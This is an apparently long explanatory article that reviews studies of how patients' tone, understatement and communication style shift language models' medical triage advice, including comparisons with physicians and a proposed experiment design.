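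The same arithmetic limits how far a listener should discount alarm. If a person always says their pain is terrible, saying so again is no evidence either way, so the chance of serious illness stays at 10%, still three times the threshold. Doctors can go wrong by treating constant complaints as a sign of health. Ten of the doctors Bruyninckx and colleagues interviewed recalled a past error with a chest-pain patient, and one reason given was that the patient was "always complaining".

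### A benchmark with hidden styles

*BayesBench* turns this structure into a test for language models. Each simulated patient has a medical condition and a communication style, and the model being tested sees neither directly. The style affects what the patient writes, but the correct urgency depends only on the condition.

The researchers conclude from this that the same evidence should produce the same prediction whatever the style. This is true if the listener has the bare symptoms or has fully worked out the style, but not if the listener has only the patient's words and is still unsure how to take them. In the worked example, severity and style are unrelated among patients as a whole, but among those who say "a bit tight", minimizers make up 77% of the seriously ill and 39% of the mildly ill. The listener therefore has to estimate severity and style together, which is the ability *BayesBench*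 measures.

The triage part uses 100 cases, 25 at each of four levels (emergency, urgent, observation and routine). Claude Opus 4.6 split each case into five to eight facts, and a simulated patient revealed one fact per message in one of four styles. "Accurate" patients report their symptoms neutrally. "Hypochondriac" patients exaggerate them and resist reassurance. "Minimizer" patients play them down and resist seeing a doctor. "Cyberchondriac" patients have read about a particular illness and fit every symptom to it.

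Seven models took the role of adviser. After each reply, the researchers asked the model how urgent the case was and which style fitted the patient. They then told the model which style it had inferred and asked about urgency again. All the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They repeated every question with the options in rotated order so that a preference for one letter, such as A, would cancel out.

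The larger models were good at recognizing styles. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest model gave the true style a probability of about 80%, while the smallest stayed much closer to chance (25%). But the models' errors about urgency stayed about the same as the conversation went on. Stating the inferred style in the question reduced the errors of several medium and large models, so these models could evidently identify a style without fully using it in their advice.

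The style label wasn't the only difference in that last comparison. Before the second urgency question, the model also had to reason aloud about what kind of patient this was, and the question included an instruction to look at "the actual underlying symptoms rather than how they're being framed". Either might have helped without the style label.

The models had trouble with more than style. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models got between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies. For observation cases, the smaller models tended to choose a more urgent level and the larger ones a less urgent level. The models responded sensibly to individual symptoms, raising their estimates more after alarming facts than after neutral or reassuring ones, but they had trouble combining the symptoms and the style into one of four levels.

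The simulated patients didn't always keep the facts fixed either. In one chest-pain case, the accurate patient has had pain "on and off" for two days, and it may ease a little with rest. The hypochondriac has an ache that "just won't go away", which might justify a more urgent answer. The minimizer says his wife insisted he ask, which adds her opinion.

The tested models come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024, and have between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They are much weaker than today's leading models. Larger models recognized style better, so current models can probably do it well. It is harder to predict from these results whether current models also make better use of style, because gains in recognizing it didn't reliably carry over to the urgency judgments.

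### How a patient's manner sways doctors

Doctors are not a perfect standard for models, even though Gourabathina and colleagues found that doctors' triage advice was less sensitive to tone than models' advice. The classic demonstration is *Evaluating Chest Pain* (Birdwell and colleagues, 1993), an experiment on 44 internists (specialists in adult medicine) who were randomly divided into three groups. Two groups each watched a video of the same actress playing a patient with chest pain, from the same script. She was businesslike in one video and "histrionic", or theatrically emotional, in the other. The interviewer's questions appeared only as text on the screen, so the interviewer's reactions could not influence the internists. The third group read a transcript.

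Half of the doctors who saw the businesslike patient suspected a heart problem, compared with 13% of those who saw the histrionic one. The first group put the chance of coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that causes most heart attacks, at 20%, and the second group put it at 10%. After both groups received identical laboratory results, their estimates no longer differed significantly. Yet 93% of the doctors who had seen the businesslike patient recommended further heart tests, compared with 53% of those who had seen the histrionic one.

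The difference in the first estimates is defensible if theatrical patients are less likely to have heart disease, but the difference in the final recommendations is much harder to defend. If two patients have the same chance of disease and a missed case would be equally harmful, they should get the same tests, whether or not the doctor has corrected for style. With only about 15 doctors in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in the final estimates, but that difference would have to be large to justify the gap in recommendations. The result is also a reason to ask models for a probability as well as advice, since a model's recommendation could change while its estimate stayed the same.

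The actress changed her delivery but not her words, so this experiment can't show how doctors respond to different phrasing. Later experiments used written cases, which are closer to what a language model receives. Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues (2017), in *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, gave 63 trainee family doctors six cases in which the patient behaved neutrally or in a distressing way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctors' diagnoses scored 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for difficult ones. The doctors liked the difficult patients less but spent about as long on their cases, so haste doesn't explain the lower scores.

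*Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2017) looked for another explanation. Seventy-four trainees in internal medicine diagnosed eight cases, half with a difficult patient and half with a neutral one, and then wrote down what they remembered. They scored 0.41 on the cases with difficult patients and 0.51 on the others, almost the same gap as in the other experiment. They remembered more of the difficult patients' behavior (26% against 18%) and slightly less of their medical findings (30% against 33%). The researchers infer that dealing with the behavior used up attention that the trainees needed for the symptoms. That is plausible, but a difference of three percentage points in the findings they remembered is small to explain so many wrong diagnoses.

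The patients' behavior made these doctors less accurate on otherwise identical cases, which means the doctors were not making a sensible correction for style. But the behavior was more extreme than the anxious or apologetic wording in most tests of models, so milder differences in tone might do less harm.

Evidence on ordinary anxiety is weaker. *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess* followed primary care patients with chest pain for a year. Doctors' guesses in the first few minutes matched the eventual diagnosis in 51% of all patients, but in 63% of those who expressed no anxiety. Anxious patients may have had conditions that were harder to guess. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes small video experiments that varied patients' emotional volatility along with other complications, such as limited English. In one experiment with 25 physicians,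 some dismissed the emotion as irrelevant, but they were more likely to miss important information when two complications occurred together.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They asked the doctors to go back over the case deliberately after making a quick diagnosis, and the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The improvement didn't depend on how the patient had behaved, so thinking again apparently did little to close the gap in accuracy between difficult and neutral patients.

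## How far do tone and style change a model's medical advice?

Researchers have run experiments like Schmidt and colleagues' on language models. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large experiment. The researchers rewrote patients' messages in nine ways and counted how often four models changed their advice. They used 147 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, and 61 cancer patients' questions from the OncQA collection. They left out cases where the patient's gender matters medically, such as ovarian cancer.

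Two of the nine rewrites changed the tone. In one example, a cancer patient with a rash on the arms and legs asks if it is a side effect of treatment. The "uncertain" version begins "I think I've developed a rash" and ends "I'm not sure." The "colorful" version begins "Oh god" and includes the question "Is this really a side effect of my treatment", which can sound as if the patient doubts that it is. Colorful language is also not the same as distress. The rewrite instructions called for "wow" and "hey" as well as "oh", and the colorful messages scored as slightly less negative in sentiment, on average, than the originals.

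The original messages already had some tone. In one, a 21-year-old on r/AskDocs describes a first seizure, says a nurse practitioner didn't believe her, and adds that her family has always treated her as if she were faking. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a little more tone to messages that already have some.

Each model played a physician and answered each message three times in prose. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to come in, or to have a test or referral. To allow for run-to-run noise, the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they resent the original message. The remaining changes, averaged over the four models, were as follows.

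| Rewrite | Extra changes in advice to manage at home (points) | Extra changes in advice to come in (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Exclamation marks for periods | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 |

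Colorful language had the largest effect on both decisions. The five typographical changes at the bottom of the table, such as stray spaces and capital letters, have almost nothing to do with how ill a person is, but they still moved the home-care advice by 6.3 points on average. Any disturbance of the text might therefore have produced about half of the effect of colorful language and nearly two-thirds of the effect of uncertain language in these models.

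The researchers also ran the test at temperature zero, but those results are hard to interpret. In the text, they assume that the original message would produce no changes and report that the rewrites changed 24% of recommendations on average. But their table lists 24% for the original message too. Colorful language is only 1.5 points higher on home care, and swapped gender is 8.5 points higher. This ranking differs from the one in the main experiment, so the temperature-zero run doesn't confirm it.

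The study is often cited for a loss of accuracy in conversation, but that result came from a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases. One AI agent played the patient and another the doctor, and the researchers checked the final diagnosis. Rewrites involving typos, spacing or gender lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average in conversations with several turns. They lowered it by 7.5 points when the model read the written case, so conversation did not make these models noticeably more fragile. The researchers left tone unchanged because they judged that the cases, which clinicians had written, had no patient's voice to alter. The test also covered only diagnosis, not decisions about how urgently someone needs care.

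### Women, and patients the model took for women

*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (MIT News) traces the project to an interest in how gender affects models' reasoning. Under most rewrites, advice on whether to come in changed more often for women than for men, and models wrongly dropped the recommendation to see a clinician for more women. Advice on home care often changed more for men, but models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to look after themselves. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

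The researchers then removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The models guessed poorly (the best was right 55% of the time), but their advice still differed between patients they took for women and those they took for men. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were female. The researchers conclude that a model's perception of gender affects its advice. But the models must base their guesses on something in the message. If they tend to guess "female" for milder complaints, the two groups would get different advice even if perceived gender had no effect on it.

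A later experiment by the same group offers a way to check this. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for female patients than for male ones. If the word "female" had caused that gap, swapping the genders should have reversed it. After the swap, MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women, even though they now described men. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the cases and not from the stated gender, although the researchers call it a female disadvantage.

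### Adding physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, ten physicians answered the same questions as the models. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios (1,954 cases in up to five versions each), 7,356 physician annotations and 226,191 model responses. Three physicians read each annotated scenario, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority vote on the original version counted as the correct answer. Just 590 scenarios are tone rewrites, because only r/AskDocs and OncQA contain messages in patients' own words.

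This time GPT-4o did the rewriting and made smaller changes, and the models answered yes or no instead of writing prose. On the original versions across the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. On the versions rewritten in a colorful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

These effects look large for an occasional "really" or "very". The scores on the r/AskDocs posts, averaged over the three decisions, help show how much of the fall is due to tone.

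| Who answered | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 78.2% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 57.9% | 55.4% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 70.3% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

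Physicians lost five points when the tone was colorful, half as much as GPT-4o, but they lost nearly as much when only the patient's gender had changed. The most likely reason is how they were scored. The physicians who read an original also voted on its correct answer, which raised their own score. Different physicians read the rewrites and didn't have this advantage, so scores would have dropped even if tone had no effect on the physicians.

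That can't explain the models' losses, since the models didn't vote. Qwen lost about 13 points on these posts whatever the rewrite, Llama lost between five and eight, and DeepSeek lost more from the gender edits than from the tone edits. Something common to all the rewrites may have caused much of the loss. GPT-4o produced them all, and it could have smoothed or altered the posts in ways it wasn't asked to. A fifth version, in which GPT-4o reworded the message without changing its tone or the patient's gender, would have separated the effect of rewording from the effects of tone and gender, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

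Tone probably has some effect of its own. GPT-4o lost more under both tones than under either gender edit, though the smallest gap was only about a point. On the OncQA messages, Qwen lost about 19 points under each tone and about eight under each gender edit. However, there were only 58 of those cases, and GPT-4o's results on them were mixed.

Because the rewrites might have changed the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 (DeepSeek). Those averages again combine the gender and tone results. For tone alone, average accuracy fell by about 5 points each for GPT-4o and Llama, 14 for DeepSeek and 15 for Qwen, and rose by half a point for MedGemma.

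The researchers chose these cases because physicians were stable on them, so that stability is not a finding about physicians. The filter removes the rewrites that most obviously changed the problem, and most of the models' losses remain. It can't remove every rewrite that changed the problem because, as the researchers point out, two versions can differ clinically and still deserve the same yes or no.

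MedGemma's consistency is not a strong reason to prefer it either. It had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original cases, and always giving the more common answer would have been more accurate. A model that told every patient to see a doctor would also give the same advice about visits however the patient wrote.

All nine models in these two experiments are older than the ones behind today's leading chatbots. The figures show that tone can change a model's advice, but they are a poor guide to how much it affects current systems. Xia tested several current systems in November 2026 and found no effect of register on diagnosis.

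### Less care or more?

The two MIT studies seem to disagree about the direction of the errors, mostly because they counted different things. *The Medium is the Message* reports that rewritten messages lead models to advise patients to stay at home. *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that models recommend unnecessary care, and that they recommend more of it when messages are rewritten.

*The Medium is the Message* mainly measures how often advice changes at all and how often it changes towards less care. It gives no rate for changes towards more care, and readers can't work one out by subtraction. For advice on whether to come in, the reported rise in changes towards less care (3.8 points) is larger than the rise in changes of any kind (2.8), so the two rates may not share a denominator. The paper does report that overall accuracy stayed about the same while errors of too little care increased.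 Other answers must therefore have improved, and some of those improvements may well have been people correctly told to come in.

*Sense and Sensitivity* compares models with physicians and counts errors in both directions. It calls unnecessary escalation "overburden", and most of the models had more of it than the physicians did even before any rewriting. In an invented example, a model triages 100 people and wrongly sends in 20 of them. After a rewrite, it keeps at home five people it had rightly sent in, and sends in eight it had rightly kept at home. A study that counts only people wrongly kept at home would report the five. *Sense and Sensitivity* would report both changes, but its readers would mostly notice that 28 people were now making a needless trip.

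The size of the effect also depends on which decision is measured. The largest effects in *The Medium is the Message* concern managing at home, where a change from "no" to "yes" counts as reduced care. A model can make that change and still advise seeing a doctor. *Sense and Sensitivity* asks the same three questions, and its instructions for physicians allow "yes" to both managing at home and coming in. One of the training examples is a cancer patient with new joint pain who should take painkillers for now and also book a visit. Physicians agreed with each other least about managing at home, so a model's answer to that question is probably also the easiest to change. The effect on advice to come in, which is closer to what people fear, was less than half as large on average.

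The same tone can change a model's advice in either direction. *Sense and Sensitivity* gives two examples from its rewrites in an uncertain tone. The physicians' majority answers stayed the same in both. In the first, a person has stomach pain after a spicy lunch and guesses that the lunch is "probably why". In the rewrite, the person says it "could be contributing". All five models saw no need for a test or referral in the original, but recommended one after the rewrite. In the second, a cancer patient has had trouble swallowing for a week. In the rewrite, the patient reports "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped advising the patient to come in and have tests.

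Both reactions make sense. Someone who is less sure that lunch is to blame leaves more room for another cause, and a symptom that is "likely" a side effect sounds already explained. The hedges changed the meaning of the two messages in slightly different ways, so an average over all "uncertain" messages can hide both effects.

The models also differed, so it is too simple to say that tone makes them send people home or makes them overcautious. On whether patients should manage at home, Qwen needlessly escalated care less often than several of the others, but under some rewrites it withheld needed care more often. On visits and tests, DeepSeek made many errors of both kinds. The 2025 researchers say they aimed to show that responses change, not that they reliably change in one direction.

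### Other voices, other tasks

Patients differ in more ways than a few added intensifiers can capture. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots and found wide variation in how people communicated and showed emotion. They then built a simulated patient whose emotional state and communication style can vary separately. The "uncertain" rewrites can't separate the two because they mix hedging with worry.

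*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) rewrites the whole text instead of adding to it. The researchers had a model retell multiple-choice medical cases as patients might tell them, and used an automated audit to check that the facts were preserved. Models were less accurate on the retellings. The retellings are closer to what a chatbot receives, but they change vocabulary, order and emphasis all at once, so it is harder to tell which change lowered accuracy.

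A patient's tone can also change the style of a model's reply without much changing its content. *DischargeSim* (2025) tested models that explain aftercare to simulated patients leaving hospital. Anxious patients received more supportive replies than neutral ones, while the accuracy and completeness of the information stayed fairly stable. A good adviser would likewise be kinder without changing the content. Among most of the Qwen models tested, the larger ones reacted less to emotional style. Consistency is easier in explaining aftercare than in triage, because there is no borderline decision for tone to change.

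### When the note says the patient is anxious

In rheumatology, the referral note often decides who sees a specialist and how soon. For *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases, rephrased each three times, and added 57 variations in demographics, clinical context and framing. They sent more than 200,000 queries to five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models read finished cases and did not interview anyone, so the patient's manner could not affect which facts they had.

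When the case described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes 13.1% of the time, compared with 4.5% at baseline. The odds were 3.2 times those for patients described as stoic, which implies a rate of roughly 4.5% for stoic patients too. In this experiment, then, describing a patient as stoic seems to have made little difference to the baseline rate. Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected such cues to matter most.

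This is a larger relative shift than most of those from rewritten messages, but the word "anxious" in a note describes the patient, whereas a frightened message only displays the fear. Anxiety is legitimate evidence for a psychological cause, so some increase might be justified. Whether a nearly threefold increase is too much depends on how often anxious patients with these symptoms have a psychological cause. The increase looks excessive because the researchers kept the underlying clinical picture fixed in each case. If the patient has an inflammatory disease, a wrong guess could delay treatment.

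Dismissive comments from the referring clinician harmed triage more directly. They significantly reduced the models' agreement with the experts about urgency, mainly by leading the models to rate cases as less urgent. Such comments add an opinion to the facts, as the wife's remark does in the invented case.

Omar and colleagues also published a study of patients' own communication style in the *American Journal of Medicine* in 2026. According to Xia, they found that style changed an AI agent's clinical advice, and others have widely cited this as evidence of bias, though the study tested relatively few registers. Xia contrasts the study's setting with tasks such as emergency triage advice, where a model receives all the information at once and cannot ask follow-up questions. This suggests that the agent in the study could question its patients. If so, apologetic and blunt patients may have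 told it different things, and some of the difference in advice would come from the information it gathered rather than from how it weighed the same facts.

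## What happens when symptoms are played down?

Friends and relatives play symptoms down too, and patients repeat what they say. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the best-known test of a chatbot's triage advice, measured the effect of such remarks. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but the company had also said that the product would recommend how urgently to see a clinician.

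The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results and vital signs. They then wrote each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, covering every combination of four features: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned a friend or relative who made light of the symptoms. The chatbot answered each of the 960 resulting prompts once, in a fresh conversation. When a prompt included the friend's or relative's remark, it came right after the patient's age and gender, before any symptoms.

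### What the odds ratio means

Half of the vignettes had one right level of urgency. For the other half, called "edge cases", the physicians accepted two neighboring levels. In 24 of the 30 edge cases, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, the two levels were seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department now.

For the edge cases, the researchers counted how often the advice differed from a baseline answer, the one given when the prompt included no remark and no obstacle to care. It differed in 8 of 240 answers without the remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). They report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect. Because the researchers sent each prompt only once, the 3.3% is also their closest measure of run-to-run noise. It is probably a little low, since the 240 answers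 without the remark seem to include the 30 baseline answers, which can't differ from themselves.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event under two conditions. Suppose the answer to one borderline vignette changes in 2 of 10 runs without a remark and in 8 of 10 with it. The odds of a change rise from 2/8 (0.25) to 8/2 (4), so the odds ratio is 16, although the answer changes only four times as often. If we add nine vignettes, also run 10 times each, whose answers never change, the totals become 2 in 100 and 8 in 100. That is still a fourfold rise, but the odds ratio is only about 4.3.

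The real data are similar. Changes were four times as common with the remark, and the odds ratio for the totals is about 4.5. The published figure is higher because Ramaswamy and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for some cases being much easier to shift than others, and it does not mean that the chatbot was 12 times as likely to change its advice.

The remark also didn't reliably make the advice less urgent. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, apply the figure of 11.7 to shifts towards less urgent care, but it covers shifts in both directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that most shifts went towards less urgent care. That majority was 21 of 40, and the 40 include eight shifts that happened without any remark. So of the 32 shifts with the remark, between 13 and 21 went towards less urgent care and the rest went towards more urgent care.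 Some of the shifts towards more urgent care could be noise, or could happen because the chatbot has learned to push back against false reassurance.

The shifts also stayed almost entirely within the range the physicians accepted, with only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers falling below it. The difference between tonight and the day after tomorrow may still matter for someone with a possible clot, but the physicians did not regard either answer as a mistake.

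### Clear cases

The study's most quoted result has little to do with the remark. Among vignettes with one right answer, the chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%). *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) disputes this rate. The emergencies were either asthma attacks, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which accounted for the other five. The researchers also tested strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, and the chatbot sent these patients to the emergency department all 128 times.

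The remark had no detectable effect on under-triage in clear cases. Among those that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the chatbot under-triaged in 20 of 112 answers without the remark and 15 of 112 with it. The researchers conclude that strong clinical signs protect against a misleading opinion, while borderline cases are more vulnerable to it. That is plausible, since one would expect near-ties to be easier to change. But the researchers counted any change of advice in the borderline cases and only under-triage in the clear ones, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

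The friend's remark had more effect on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the original prompts for the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies. Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without the remark, but in only one of eight with it. For asthma the count fell from five to two, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 advised emergency care every time. A friend's remark can therefore lead at least one capable model to miss a clear emergency, though the evidence is only a handful of answers about one case.

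One of the journal's reviewers found the prompts unlike anything a real patient would write and asked whether the researchers had tried others. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used one template and tested no alternative wordings. The same reviewer objected that the chatbot hadn't really faced 960 tests if most of the variations made no difference to its answers, and the researchers agreed.

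### Whose opinion is it?

A friend's reassurance is testimony, like the wife's remark in the invented case, and a sensible listener might give it a little weight. A chatbot that changes its advice after "my friend says it's nothing" could be deferring to the friend, reacting to the mild words, or responding to the addition of any sentence. The ChatGPT Health study can't separate these explanations because it compares the remark only with no remark.

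A language model may give an opinion more weight when it is stated firmly or comes from an expert. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, now old, exam questions together with a wrong opinion from other physicians. The physicians were either novices or experts, and they had either "ruled out" the correct answer or considered that it "might not be" correct. The researchers report that firm opinions lowered accuracy the most and that expert opinions lowered it more than novice ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most, while some small open models occasionally did better with the misleading opinion.

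Two details weaken this result. The prompts told the models to choose the answer "accordingly", so a model that followed the opinion was partly following an instruction. The supplement also swaps the labels "hedged" and "definitive" compared with the main text. This is probably a mistake only in the supplement, but if the analysis contains the same error, the finding about tone would be reversed.

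If the finding holds, hedging makes models rely less on a claim. That is useful when a doctor's claim is mistaken, but it could be harmful when a patient who really is sweating writes "I think I'm sweating." Lim and colleagues did not test how patients word their own symptoms.

### Saying less and saying it mildly

People can play down a tight chest by describing it mildly or by leaving out facts. The understated message in the invented case uses mild words but still mentions the sweating and the 40 minutes, so a less urgent answer to it is a mistake. "Chest's a bit tight, nothing dramatic" is just as mild and omits both facts. A less urgent answer to that message may be reasonable given what it contains, though it would be better to ask for more information. Real patients often use mild words and leave out facts at the same time, like the one who said their ear was "not as bad" and mentioned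 the discharge only when the doctor asked.

In a second test, Lim and colleagues removed one of six kinds of information at a time from the exam cases. On the easier set of questions, accuracy fell most without the examination findings or the test results. On the harder set, it fell most without the history, which includes the main complaint and when it began. Someone typing at home usually has little besides the history to give, so leaving out part of it may reduce accuracy more for them than for a doctor who can also supply test results.

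Shorter messages don't always get worse advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models 17 scenarios in a structured clinical format, in lay language, and in a brief form that a patient might type. When the models had to choose one of four levels, they were right 68.0%, 66.1% and 61.2% of the time, differences that could be due to chance (p = 0.098). In the asthma scenario, the models answered correctly 25 out of 25 times with the brief message, but 12 out of 25 times with the longer lay one. A shorter message can leave out reassuring details as well as alarming ones. ChatGPT Health had justified its asthma advice by noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

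Patients can also report all the facts but stress the wrong ones. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a model play patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. These patients emphasized the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 82.3% when patients described the same cases evenly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among four options.

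When a reasoning model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the same conversations, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of the systems. This suggests that the transcripts contained much of the information needed and that the first models had weighed it badly. But besides playing symptoms down, these patients argued for a particular wrong answer, which then appeared among the options. The test also measured diagnosis, not urgency.

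### Understated suicidal thoughts

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that directs users to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each written in two versions with 16 variants per version. It appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a suicide method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and history, and never when the message also included normal test results.

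In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, a senior member of the team calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts better support a weaker but still alarming claim, that the alerts were erratic. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another.

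These scenarios differ in their facts, so we can't tell from them what effect understatement has. In one that Marimuthu and colleagues reprint, a new parent mentions a "fleeting" thought of an overdose, calls the thoughts terrifying, and adds, "I don't want to die". The banner never appeared for this scenario. The word "fleeting" or the denial may have contributed, but possibly neither did. The banner is also a feature of the platform, so its absence is weak evidence about how the model itself judged the danger.

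Researchers don't agree on how to classify understated statements like these. In the ChatGPT Health study, the correct advice for a patient with worsening depression who wishes not to wake up is to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, counts a similar wish as suicidal ideation only when it appears alongside other indirect signs. The same response could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

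*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of indirect statements, with 10,003 messages about suicide, self-harm and distress, based mostly on posts from Singaporean online communities. Experts who advised on it pointed to coded phrases such as "sewer slide" for suicide. The collection also allows for harmless exaggeration, such as "Work is killing me today." Some messages keep the wording of the original posts, and models rewrote the rest as chat messages, searches or answers to a triage form. Two of the researchers checked samples of the rewrites and judged that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original.

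Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, replied to 2,001 of the messages. Three other models then judged whether each reply did what a peer supporter or clinician would want. The replies offered support in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases that called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that called for one. This gap is worrying when people understate their risk, because a question is often the only way to find out what a vague remark means.

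The standard behind these figures is not very reliable, though. It comes from automated imitations of six practitioners, each based on 30 annotated cases, and on average two practitioners agreed on only about 55% of their labels. Tan and colleagues also did not pair indirect messages with direct ones about the same danger, so their results can't show how much the indirectness mattered.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) defines a "robustness gap" as the difference in detection between explicit posts, such as "I want to kill myself", and implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me". But these are different posts by different people, who may also differ in how much danger they are in.

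### Isolating the patient's own understatement

Almost no evidence isolates what happens when patients understate their own symptoms and every fact stays the same, so nobody can yet say with confidence how often writing "a bit tight" instead of "tight" leads to a worse answer. The minimizers in *BayesBench* come closest, but their messages sometimes add facts or other people's opinions. The "uncertain" rewrites by Gourabathina and colleagues mix understatement with doubt, the rheumatology notes only describe patients as stoic, and Xia's styles don't include understatement.

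The missing experiment would vary mildness and omission separately. For the 54-year-old, it might use these four messages:

| | All facts given | Duration and sweating left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I'm 54. My chest is tight, it's been 40 minutes, and I'm sweating. I've had to sit down." | "I'm 54. My chest is tight. I've had to sit down." |
| Played down | "54 here. Chest's a bit tight, 40 minutes now, and I'm a little sweaty. I've had to sit down. Probably nothing." | "54 here. Chest's a bit tight. I've had to sit down. Probably nothing." |

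Comparing the rows shows the effect of milder wording, and comparing the columns shows the effect of leaving out details. Every message mentions having to sit down, because this gives some indication of how bad the tightness is, whatever the patient calls it. Mild wording should matter more in the right-hand column, where there is less other information to judge by. If it matters just as much in the left-hand column, the model is probably giving the wording too much weight.

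Two more versions would test the role of testimony. In one, a friend would say "probably nothing" instead of the patient. In the other, an irrelevant sentence of the same length would replace the remark. Researchers would send every version equally often, and clinicians who didn't know the purpose of the test would rate the urgency of each. The cases must include borderline and minor complaints as well as emergencies, to detect models that tell everyone to go to hospital.

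Rewording suicidal thoughts would need more care. Clinicians grade a passive wish to be dead differently from an intention to act, so replacing one with the other would change the facts as well as the tone. The researchers would have to state the same intention, plan and past behavior in both messages and vary only how the patient talks about them.

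## Does wording matter more when the model holds a conversation?

Many tests of wording give a model one message and take its first answer. Chatbots can also ask questions, which could make a mild opening either harmless or more dangerous. Suppose the 54-year-old writes only "Chest's a bit tight, nothing dramatic." If the model asks how long it has lasted and whether there is any sweating, the answers reveal the emergency. But the mild opening might lead the model to ask about heavy lifting and suggest a warm bath, so that the sweating never comes up. The second outcome is a concern because patients often mention the ordinary explanation first and the alarming sign later.

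### What models do with later facts

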